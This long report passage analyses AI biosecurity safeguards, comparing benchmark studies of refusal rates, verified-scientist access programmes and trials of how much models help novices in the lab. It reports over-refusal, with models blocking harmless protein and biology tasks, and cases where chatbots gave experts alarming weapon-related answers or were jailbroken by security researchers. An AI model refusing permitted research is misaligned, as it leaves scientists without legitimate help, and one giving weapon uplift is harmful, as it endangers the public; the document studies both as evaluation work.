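| Where does it act? | Classifiers on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Input or output: — | Trained refusals, plus input and topical filters on some products. Which products: — | Muse Spark: — Muse Glimmer: whoever runs it can leave a filter out. |
| What are its error rates? | — | Grok 4.1's filter missed 3% of plain restricted biology requests. False positives: — | — |
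| What happens to a flagged user? | — | A refusal with no fallback, monitoring, and possible loss of the account after a serious incident. Criteria for lesser cases: — | Muse Spark: — Muse Glimmer: Meta cannot act against people who run it themselves. |

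## Outside tests of several developers' models

Each developer tests its filter on questions it chose itself, so comparing the published error rates doesn't show which filter is strictest. During 2026, several outside groups gave the same prompts to different companies' models. They mostly found that Claude refuses more biology requests than its large American rivals, but their estimates of how often a given model refuses harmless requests differ widely.

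### Counting the numbers in an answer

In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) asked popular chatbots 73 harmless questions, worded as a novice would word them, on subjects ranging from microbiology to astronomy and electronics. The questions did not ask for numbers, but he scored each answer by counting the numbers in it, such as times, temperatures and percentages, because he expected practical explanations to contain them.

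| Model | Questions | Average answer (characters) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 3,400 | Highest of the first three models on 78% of questions |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 73 | 2,000 | Zero on more than half |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 1,700 | Sparse answers, and three wrongful blocks |
| Muse Spark | 21 | 5,000 | Higher than Gemini on 13 questions |

This score rewards length and style. Under Richter's rules, "30–35 minutes at 220°C (428°F)" in a recipe would get four points, and "half an hour in a very hot oven" would get none. Both ends of a range count, and so does a unit conversion.

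Richter treats a zero as overmoderation, which is hard to accept because one of ChatGPT's zeros was on the strength of steel, a subject a biology filter should not affect. He suspects that some process removes detail from the text after the model has written it, because ChatGPT's pictures were often correct when the text beside them lacked detail. A habit of giving beginners short, plain answers would produce much the same result.

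The three wrongful blocks are better evidence. Claude refused harmless questions about storing protein samples and general bacterial growth, probably because of its biology filter. Three in 73 is about 4%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The rate among the biology questions alone must have been higher.

Richter's second test used 10 harmless prompts and 11 "edge cases", which contained a small hint of bad intent. Going by his notes, Gemini missed the hint or gave worrying detail in eight of the 11, Muse Spark in six, and ChatGPT and Claude in two each. But only four of the edge cases involved gene editing or pathogens. Others hinted at self-harm or at secretly adding sugar to someone's food, so the results are weak evidence about biology filters. Claude and Muse Spark blocked four of the harmless prompts without explanation, which Richter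 attributes to keywords. This is one of the few outside observations of Meta's safeguards. Meta claims that Muse Spark refuses 98% of bioweapons requests.

Richter wrote the questions and judged the answers alone, but he published links to the conversations, so readers can check his judgement.

### Three tests of harmless biology

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, designed a much more careful test. They took 47 computational tasks, mostly in protein design, and wrote each one three times, changing little except the target. In the first version the target is an ordinary human protein, in the second it comes from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the third it is a toxin or belongs to one of the most tightly controlled agents. They sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. These are the refusal rates for some of the American models:

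| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or controlled agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Weidener and colleagues rate the models by Youden's J, which here is

J = refusal rate on the riskiest targets − refusal rate on the harmless ones

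Grok 4.20 has the highest J, at 0.79, and Claude Opus 4.7 has 0.23. This ranking assumes that a model should refuse the riskiest version of a request, which is debatable. In the published example, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote. A high J mainly shows that a model's refusals follow the official lists of dangerous agents. Someone developing an antitoxin would find Grok almost as unhelpful as Claude.

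By the same argument, Gemini's low refusal rate could reflect laxity or good judgement. Weidener and colleagues also ran 15 prompts that openly aimed at harm. Gemini refused 96% of those and the other four models in the table refused all of them, so the dispute is about dual-use requests rather than blatant ones.

The test is firmer evidence about Opus 4.7 than users' complaints in April were. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompt showed the opposite pattern. Twenty-one of the 23 prompts concerned human proteins. Both versions already refused every prompt about the riskiest targets, so the extra strictness had no benefit that this test could measure.

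Marshall and colleagues found the same dip with BioTIER. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the harmless questions, while most of Anthropic's other heavily safeguarded models answered between 86% and 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of the 52 models they tested. It refused 96.4% of the restricted questions (the catastrophic and dual-use tiers) but answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless ones. Most models from other companies answered more than 98% of the harmless questions.

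The 76.3% figure probably understates how well Sonnet 4.6 would serve an ordinary biology student, because its wrongful refusals clustered in questions that experts had written to be close to the restricted topics. Claude models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues say funders had no part in the design or analysis.

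In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a third group (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which use files and software to work through a task in many steps. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard that only careful analysis would reveal. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

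That result follows partly from the test's design. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones avoided obvious warning signs. The result is good evidence that the safeguards react mostly to wording, but it doesn't show that they do worse than chance on the requests people usually send. The testers also have an interest in the outcome, because they make or use AI tools for biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, describing his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

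The results of the three tests differ most for GPT-5.5. It refused at most about 2% of BioTIER's harmless questions, but 44% of the routine agent tasks and 57.9% of the design tasks with human targets. Much of the gap must come from what each group put in its harmless set, since a question about biology is very different from a request to design a protein. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because something other than biological risk may have been stopping the answers. Weidener and colleagues included programming tasks as a control and expected well-calibrated models to refuse almost none of them, but GPT-5.5 refused 97%.

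### Who refused, and on what day

Outside testers usually can't tell a classifier block from a trained refusal. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused ordinary medical exam questions. They concluded that outside tests could not determine whether Anthropic's biology classifier was acting well outside its stated scope or a safeguard the company had not described was responsible.

Where companies provide error messages, researchers can use them to help tell a filter's refusals from the model's own. Wintermute and colleagues searched their logs for the wording or code that each provider uses when its filter intervenes. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the routine tasks was 44%, and the filter accounted for 40 of those percentage points. But when a filter acts first, researchers can't see what the model would have done, so the remaining four points don't measure the model's own caution.

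The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%, but in at least one setup GPT-5.5 itself also turned away 20% of the routine tasks. Few runs got past the filters, so these figures are rough.

Weidener and colleagues found indirect signs of a filter at Anthropic. Of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy, as one would expect from a filter with a few standard messages. When the researchers changed the general instructions that a model receives before the conversation, the refusal rates of two Claude models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. This is also consistent with a filter, since a separate classifier should be less affected by such instructions than a model is.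 But Claude was already refusing nearly all the riskier prompts, so its rates had less room to move.

Even a correct result can expire within weeks. Marshall and colleagues first ran four leading models in May and then repeated the test on 2 July with identical questions and grading. These are the shares of restricted questions that each model refused:

| Model | May | 2 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
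| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

GPT-5.5 was about 22 points stricter than Gemini in May and 21 points more lenient in July, although neither model's name had changed. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but nearly all of them did by July. Google had evidently switched on a filter or greatly extended one. The filtering became much stricter on this test, but the share of harmless questions that Gemini answered changed by no more than about two points.

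### Alarming transcripts

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation from April, describes more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave experts disturbing answers. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Another scientist asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have helped an attacker. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was so shaken by an unreleased model's answers that he went for a walk. He had tested the model for a company he could not name.

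Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. She also said the company accepted some wrongful refusals out of caution.

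The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists plan an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people using AI. The newspaper withheld the dangerous details, so readers can't check the experts' assessments.

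The transcripts prove that these failures happen at more than one company, but not how often, because nobody reports how many conversations the experts had in total. Twelve bad answers would be a failure rate of 6% in 200 attempts, but 0.06% in 20,000.

Experts who keep trying will get past almost any filter, as persistent attackers would. Even if a filter let through only 0.5% of their requests, 500 attempts would give them a 92% chance of at least one alarming transcript. A reader can therefore learn very little about how strict the filter was from that transcript alone.

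Anecdotes about wrongful refusals have the same weakness. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. That is a serious failure if the work was as legitimate as it sounds, but there is again no count of the requests that went through. The same article reports that Cisco's security researchers got past the safeguards of 15 models from five developers in 8% to 88% of attempts.

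### An audit of the companies' claims

In August 2025, before any of these tests, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had published about their safeguards. Until that spring, the companies had said their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, but by August they were saying that the models might have them and that safeguards would prevent misuse.

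Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined their plans reasonably well and given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, although neither had made a complete case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing, and he found xAI's claims dubious, partly because Grok did not refuse direct requests about making a well-known nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have intended this if its filters were narrow but effective, but he could not tell whether they were narrow or broken because xAI had not yet said what they covered.

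The audit is now mainly of historical interest. Within months, xAI published its filter's scope and miss rate, though it later dropped the detailed scope from its safety policy. OpenAI has since tested the two stages of its monitoring together. The July run of BioTIER is more informative about Google's filter than anything available to Stein-Perlman.

Company reports are still difficult to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three of them against STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, but STREAM covers what models can do, not how well filters work. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found that there was no agreed way to judge how effective filters are or compare them across models.

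### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a set of harmless prompts as well as a set of harmful ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scores a model as safer the more hazardous questions it refuses, so its scores, like xAI's 2025 release target, put no limit on strictness. The two sets should also be similar in topic and wording, as they are in RefusalBench, or a filter that only spots keywords will score well. Results for dual-use prompts are best reported separately, since the developers disagree about whether a model should answer them.

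The set of harmless prompts has to be fairly large. Measuring a wrongful refusal rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 different prompts, more than three times as many as BioTIER has. Sending the same prompt ten times shows whether a model is consistent, but is not a substitute for using different prompts.

Testers should run every model on the same day, because three of the four models changed so much between May and July. They should also reach every model by the same kind of route. The Logic, reporting on a Canadian audit of harmful content other than biology, says ChatGPT's consumer app filtered better than the model OpenAI offers to developers. The audit, Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), also found wide differences between providers. Weidener and colleagues reached some models directly and others through intermediaries such as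 Amazon's cloud service, which may have affected their results. Because filtering can differ between versions of a product, GovAI wants companies to report on each major version separately.

Test results also depend on whether a model falls back to another after refusing. When the Times asked Claude about a particular agricultural threat, Claude refused and suggested an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Testers need to record both the refusal and the final answer, since the refusal alone would count as a success for the filter and the answer alone as a failure.

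Finally, testers should publish both error rates and not just a combined score. Youden's J gives a percentage point of wrongful refusals the same weight as a percentage point of harmful requests answered, and few developers would agree with that. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 18.3 percentage points more of the riskiest RefusalBench prompts than Grok 4.20 did, and 30.3 points more of the harmless ones. Suppose the same rates held in real use, every request of the riskiest kind came from an attacker, and there was one such request for every 100,000 harmless ones. Claude's stricter behaviour would then prevent more damage than it caused only if answering an attacker did more than about 166,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless request. A developer who puts that ratio at a million would choose Claude's behaviour, even though Grok has the higher J.

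## Access programmes for verified scientists

The filters in those tests had no information about who was asking. A developer can get that information by checking a user's identity, employer and purpose, and OpenAI and Anthropic now loosen their filters for scientists they have approved.

### How verification changes the decision

Under the decision rule in the first section, a developer should block a request when the probability that the sender means harm exceeds c / (c + L), where c is the harm from a wrongful block and L is the expected loss from answering an attacker. Verification changes that probability for the same request by narrowing the group of people who might have sent it.

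Suppose n legitimate people ask a question for every attacker who asks it. If a share a of the legitimate people pass verification, along with a share b of the attackers, the odds that a verified sender means harm are

b / (a × n)

and the odds for an unverified sender are

(1 − b) / ((1 − a) × n).

The table applies the invented values n = 20,000, a = 60% and b = 1% to the two developers from the first section, who both put c at one dollar but disagree about L.

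| Who is asking | Chance of harm | Developer with L = $10,000 | Developer with L = $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, with no verification | 1 in 20,000 | Answers | Blocks |
| A verified user | 1 in 1.2 million | Answers | Answers |
| An unverified user, once verification exists | about 1 in 8,100 | Blocks | Blocks |

Verification clearly helps the developer with the higher estimate of L. That developer previously blocked everyone, and now 60% of legitimate users get an answer while nobody is worse off. The developer with the lower estimate previously answered everyone. Once most scientists are verified, attackers make up a larger share of unverified users, so under the same rule this developer should start blocking all unverified users. An access programme can therefore justify a stricter public filter. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has tightened a filter for this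 reason, but descriptions of these programmes tend to omit this drawback.

The formula also shows that admitting more scientists is not risky in itself, because doubling both a and b doesn't change the chance that a verified user intends harm. And c is probably higher for verified users, because a virologist who can't finish an experiment loses more than a curious reader does. This is another reason to answer them.

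### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI's first access programme appears to date from 2025, since the company ties it to the system card for ChatGPT agent. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponization and other acute risks and continues to monitor for abuse.

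The second route has a public application form. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the use of its main models for biology. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public-health work, biosecurity, regulatory compliance and "institutionally supervised scientific education". They also include "life-sciences diligence", presumably the checks investors make before investing in a biology company.

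OpenAI asks the organisation to confirm that it has:

- misconduct policies and ways to report misconduct, such as anonymous reporting
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme

The organisation must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the terms mention no appeal.

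The third route is GPT-Rosalind, a separate reasoning model that OpenAI built for life-science research. OpenAI directs organisations to it if they need its most capable biology models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces two ways to get access besides the ordinary application. Selected US government bodies and allied partners can get access for approved public-health and biodefence work. OpenAI will also sponsor access for qualified developers worldwide who are building defensive tools.

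One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones. Its work shows why defenders need a looser filter, since assessing the threat from an unfamiliar sequence requires reasoning about what would make it harmful. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up the screening of mutant enzymes, partly for medicines and partly to characterise new biological threats. OpenAI has also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccine development. OpenAI promises appropriate controls in its announcement but does not specify what the model still refuses.

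### Anthropic's route to Mythos

Researchers could apply for exemptions from Anthropic's earlier, narrower filters, and these exemptions became more important when Fable 5 launched with a much broader filter. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of their questions. Anthropic was already planning to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

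The US government's order against the two models interrupted access. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that even after the government lifted its restrictions, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. Anthropic says it restored those organisations' access after the government approved, so the company was not deciding alone who could use the model.

Anthropic made its existing models cheaper for scientists without loosening their biological-weapons filters. It opened 10,000 subscription seats, free or at $15 a month, to academic and nonprofit laboratories for a year, and offered up to $50,000 in usage credits per project. Biologists and chemists on the subscription plan were still limited to Opus-class models. The credits involve a biosecurity screening but do not give access to non-public models. Claude Science, the company's research app, has the same safeguards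 as the rest of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*.

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, does loosen the filter. R&D World reported that in early September the programme was invitation-only and gave selected US organisations access to Mythos. By mid-November, life scientists could apply, and approved ones could use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reviews applicants' credentials, security and ethics, and grants access for Standard Use and High-risk Use separately.

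Approved users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days so that it can monitor them. It is working on a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, eligible cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements say that Anthropic stores nothing can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. Having its conversations stored could deter a drug company with secrets to protect.

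A rejected application probably limits a scientist more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's best model gives an unverified virologist a general answer without the practical detail. If she asks Anthropic's Fable 5.2, her question goes to Opus 5, a much weaker model.

### Google and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Google does not appear to have a comparable programme that scientists can apply to. Its clearest commitment is part of the UK government's plan for an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will work on early detection of biological threats and on vaccines and treatments. The plan, as published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, includes £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from AI companies.

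OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind has promised research collaborations and "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models. Its promise is much weaker, but Google had less reason to hurry because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most dual-use requests in the outside tests until its filtering became stricter in mid-2026.

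The lab shows that Anthropic is willing to give trusted access to an institution outside the United States, at least a government-backed one. If the lab shares what it builds, it could also help British scientists who would struggle to get access themselves.

### Three applicants

The first example is a virologist at a US university who is developing a vaccine and needs help with a failing experiment. Vaccine work is an approved use at OpenAI, but she needs authority to apply on the university's behalf, so she may well have to talk to its administrators first. A large university probably already has misconduct policies and background checks, though it may not have anyone responsible for monitoring its staff's use of AI models. If the university has a service agreement, she could also try the special access programme. If the vaccine is for epidemic preparedness, she could also apply for sponsored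 use of GPT-Rosalind.

At Anthropic, she would apply to the verification programme, and would presumably need a High-risk Use grant for work with live virus. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, she also qualifies for the cheap subscriptions if she runs her own laboratory, and can add her team. If she is a junior researcher, the head of her laboratory has to apply. Either way, the subscription does not include access to Mythos.

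The second applicant works at a five-person start-up in Brazil that is developing a diagnostic test. OpenAI's trusted-access terms do not require applicants to be based in the US, and diagnostics are an approved use. The controls are harder to meet. OpenAI's examples include separation of duties, which means that no single person should hold all the powers of a privileged role, and a company of five has few people to divide them among. Agreeing to cover OpenAI's legal costs is also more serious for a start-up than for a university. Rosalind Biodefense may suit the company better, since OpenAI welcomes applications from "mission-driven companies" and pays for the access.

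Her prospects at Anthropic are less clear. In its November description of Mythos 5.2, the company refers to vetted organisations without limiting them to the United States, but it does not say that it has lifted the earlier limit. Anthropic has given foreign organisations access to a restricted model before. Before the government's order, it expanded Project Glasswing, its access programme for cyberdefenders, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. The start-up can't use the scientists' subscription, which is only for academic and nonprofit institutions.

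The third applicant, a student with no institution, has almost no chance at either company. OpenAI requires an affiliation and accepts educational use only under institutional supervision, while Anthropic gives Mythos access to organisations. He can still use the public models, which are now mostly good enough for coursework but will often be inadequate for research. A university student with the same knowledge and the same question could get access through a supervisor.

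The programmes therefore mostly exclude people without an organisation to vouch for them, such as independent researchers, members of community laboratories and retired scientists. An investment firm assessing a biotech company has a clearer route into OpenAI's programme than any of them. Both companies use affiliation as a proxy for trustworthiness. This is reasonable because an institution can supervise its members and has something to lose, but it provides little information about people who have no institution.

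### Unequal access

One objection is that these rules favour rich institutions in rich countries. Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and its free credits have not covered non-public models. OpenAI's sponsorship avoids this problem, but only for defensive projects.

Defenders of verification can reply that the realistic alternative is a strict filter for everyone. This is convincing for a developer that estimates L to be high and would otherwise refuse both the virologist and the student, but less convincing for one that estimates L to be low and could answer both. The reply also depends on the programmes admitting a large share of the scientists who need them, which nobody outside the companies can check.

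Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many scientists have applied, how many it has approved or how long they waited. Anthropic's 10,000 seats don't count here, because they don't unlock Mythos. The missing figures matter because a programme that approves 60% of legitimate applicants in a week solves much of the problem that strict filters create, while one that approves 5% after three months mostly serves to justify keeping the filters strict.

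### Private companies judging science

Some scientists will object to asking a software company whether their research is legitimate. Anthropic's position is especially awkward because it does biology itself, so a drug company that applies for Mythos may have to describe its project to a potential competitor. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, describes Anthropic's laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, its purchase of the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and its plan to run drug programmes.

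Anthropic's scientists also had the best tools before other users did. When the company published protein-design results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, its most capable model still blocked life-science research for other users, as *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges. The same post called an access programme for scientists one of the company's highest priorities.

Anthropic says it will work in areas that traditional drug companies find financially unattractive, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. There is no evidence that the company has turned down an applicant for commercial reasons, but applicants cannot rule that out. It could remove much of the suspicion by letting outside scientists review applications or hear appeals.

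OpenAI limits trusted access to "institutionally authorized" research, so it relies partly on a judgement the institution has already made. This seems wise, because a university knows far more about its own virologists than OpenAI could learn from a form. Giving the decision to a government would create other problems. The US government's involvement in Mythos led to a limit based on an organisation's location, which is a poor guide to whether its scientists are trustworthy.

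### Insiders and stolen accounts

Verification works badly against attackers who really are scientists, and better identity checks would not help, because their credentials are genuine. Suppose one attacker in ten is a scientist, these attackers pass at the same 60% rate as other scientists, and no other attacker passes. Then b is 6%, and the chance that a verified user means harm is 1 in 200,000. The developer with the higher estimate of L would have to block verified users again.

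This is less serious for two reasons. First, OpenAI still blocks weaponization help for approved institutions, which removes the answers with the highest L. If the remaining answers have an L of $10,000 rather than $1 million, the developer can safely give them at 1 in 200,000. Second, a trained insider needs less help than a novice, although he can also make better use of whatever he gets. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously, since its higher capability threshold is about helping experts.

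Stolen accounts are easier to deal with, at least in principle. A thief gets the looser filter and the benefit of the doubt, so access reviews that remove former employees are worthwhile. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule helps only when someone notices the theft. A thief who uses a virologist's account to ask the kind of questions a virologist would ask may not stand out, but investigators can still review the conversations Anthropic stores for 30 days.

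## What the filters prevent: the evidence on uplift

These filters burden scientists with blocked questions and application forms. Their benefit to the public depends on whether an unfiltered model helps people do dangerous biology, whether a filter removes that help, and whether a stricter filter removes more of it. Researchers have run experiments on how much models help, but the evidence on what filters remove is almost entirely indirect.

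The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with only the other resources available to them, usually the internet.

### A laboratory trial without filters

In early 2025, AI models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). One of METR's researchers then worked with the non-profit Active Site to test whether such a model would help a novice in the laboratory.

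*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The other half had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy.

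The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models didn't help, though its result is often read that way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

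The other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. In that analysis, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%.

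A factor of 1.4 per task could compound into a large difference. If it applied independently to each of five tasks in a row, the chance of finishing them all would rise more than fivefold. The direct comparison across the three core tasks shows a decrease instead, but it rests on nine people.

The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Forecasters seem to give these a lot of weight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement, and the forecasters had greatly overestimated completion rates in the original trial, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without.

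### Why written tests show larger gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large effect in the same month. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI as without it. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

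The two studies probably got different results because they counted different things as success. Both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference. In a written test, a novice can hand in the model's answer, and the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In a laboratory, a novice who has the answer still has to carry out the work.

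Part of the uplift on written tasks also seems to come from finding the right source. On one long virology task, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper at the start, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed most of the advantage of having AI. The task had other problems, including a mistake in the instructions, so the result is only weak evidence.

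Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models in the laboratory trial often got the knowledge wrong, so missing hand skills may not fully explain why novices failed. They reread participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, which starts with a choice that needs only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials were counted as having ordered the correct ones. But many of them had ordered several options. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right DNA and the right method, and 12 succeeded.

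The success rate was 20% among all 60 novices and 41% among the 29 whose approach could have worked. The second figure probably overstates the novices' hand skills, because those who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful. It still suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

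Anthropic's own studies also found uplift in written planning but no sign of it in laboratory work. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. An earlier laboratory pilot in 2024 found no sign of uplift, but it had eight participants, and both groups did surprisingly well on its basic tasks, which left little room for a model to help.

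The planning trials most closely resemble the threat that the filters address. But a plan that a grader rates highly could still fail in the laboratory, for the same reasons that most participants in the laboratory trial failed.

### What 2025 models can't tell us about current ones

The newest models in the laboratory trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants got only in the second half. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. According to the Hindustan Times article, by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the virology test, where experts had averaged 22%.

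I would therefore expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift, but nobody can say how much. Test scores were already a poor guide in 2025, when models that outscored virologists made no clear difference to how novices performed in the laboratory. Some obstacles may also not shrink as models improve. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

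No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. Much of the newer evidence, including Anthropic's exercise with teams and Mythos 5.2, concerns experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, predicts that experts will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, not entirely new skills. That kind of uplift matters for Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, but it is weak evidence about the novices whom most of the filters were designed to stop.

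### Nobody seems to have tested the filters against uplift

A limited search found no study that measured people's performance with filters on and off, or at two levels of strictness. One may exist, but the public case for filters currently combines evidence that models may help people with separate evidence that filters catch many prohibited requests.

Comparing the two large studies doesn't show how much uplift the filters prevent, because their tasks were completely different. Hong and colleagues ran their models without classifiers and found little uplift, while Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place and found a lot. This difference isn't evidence that safeguards increase uplift.

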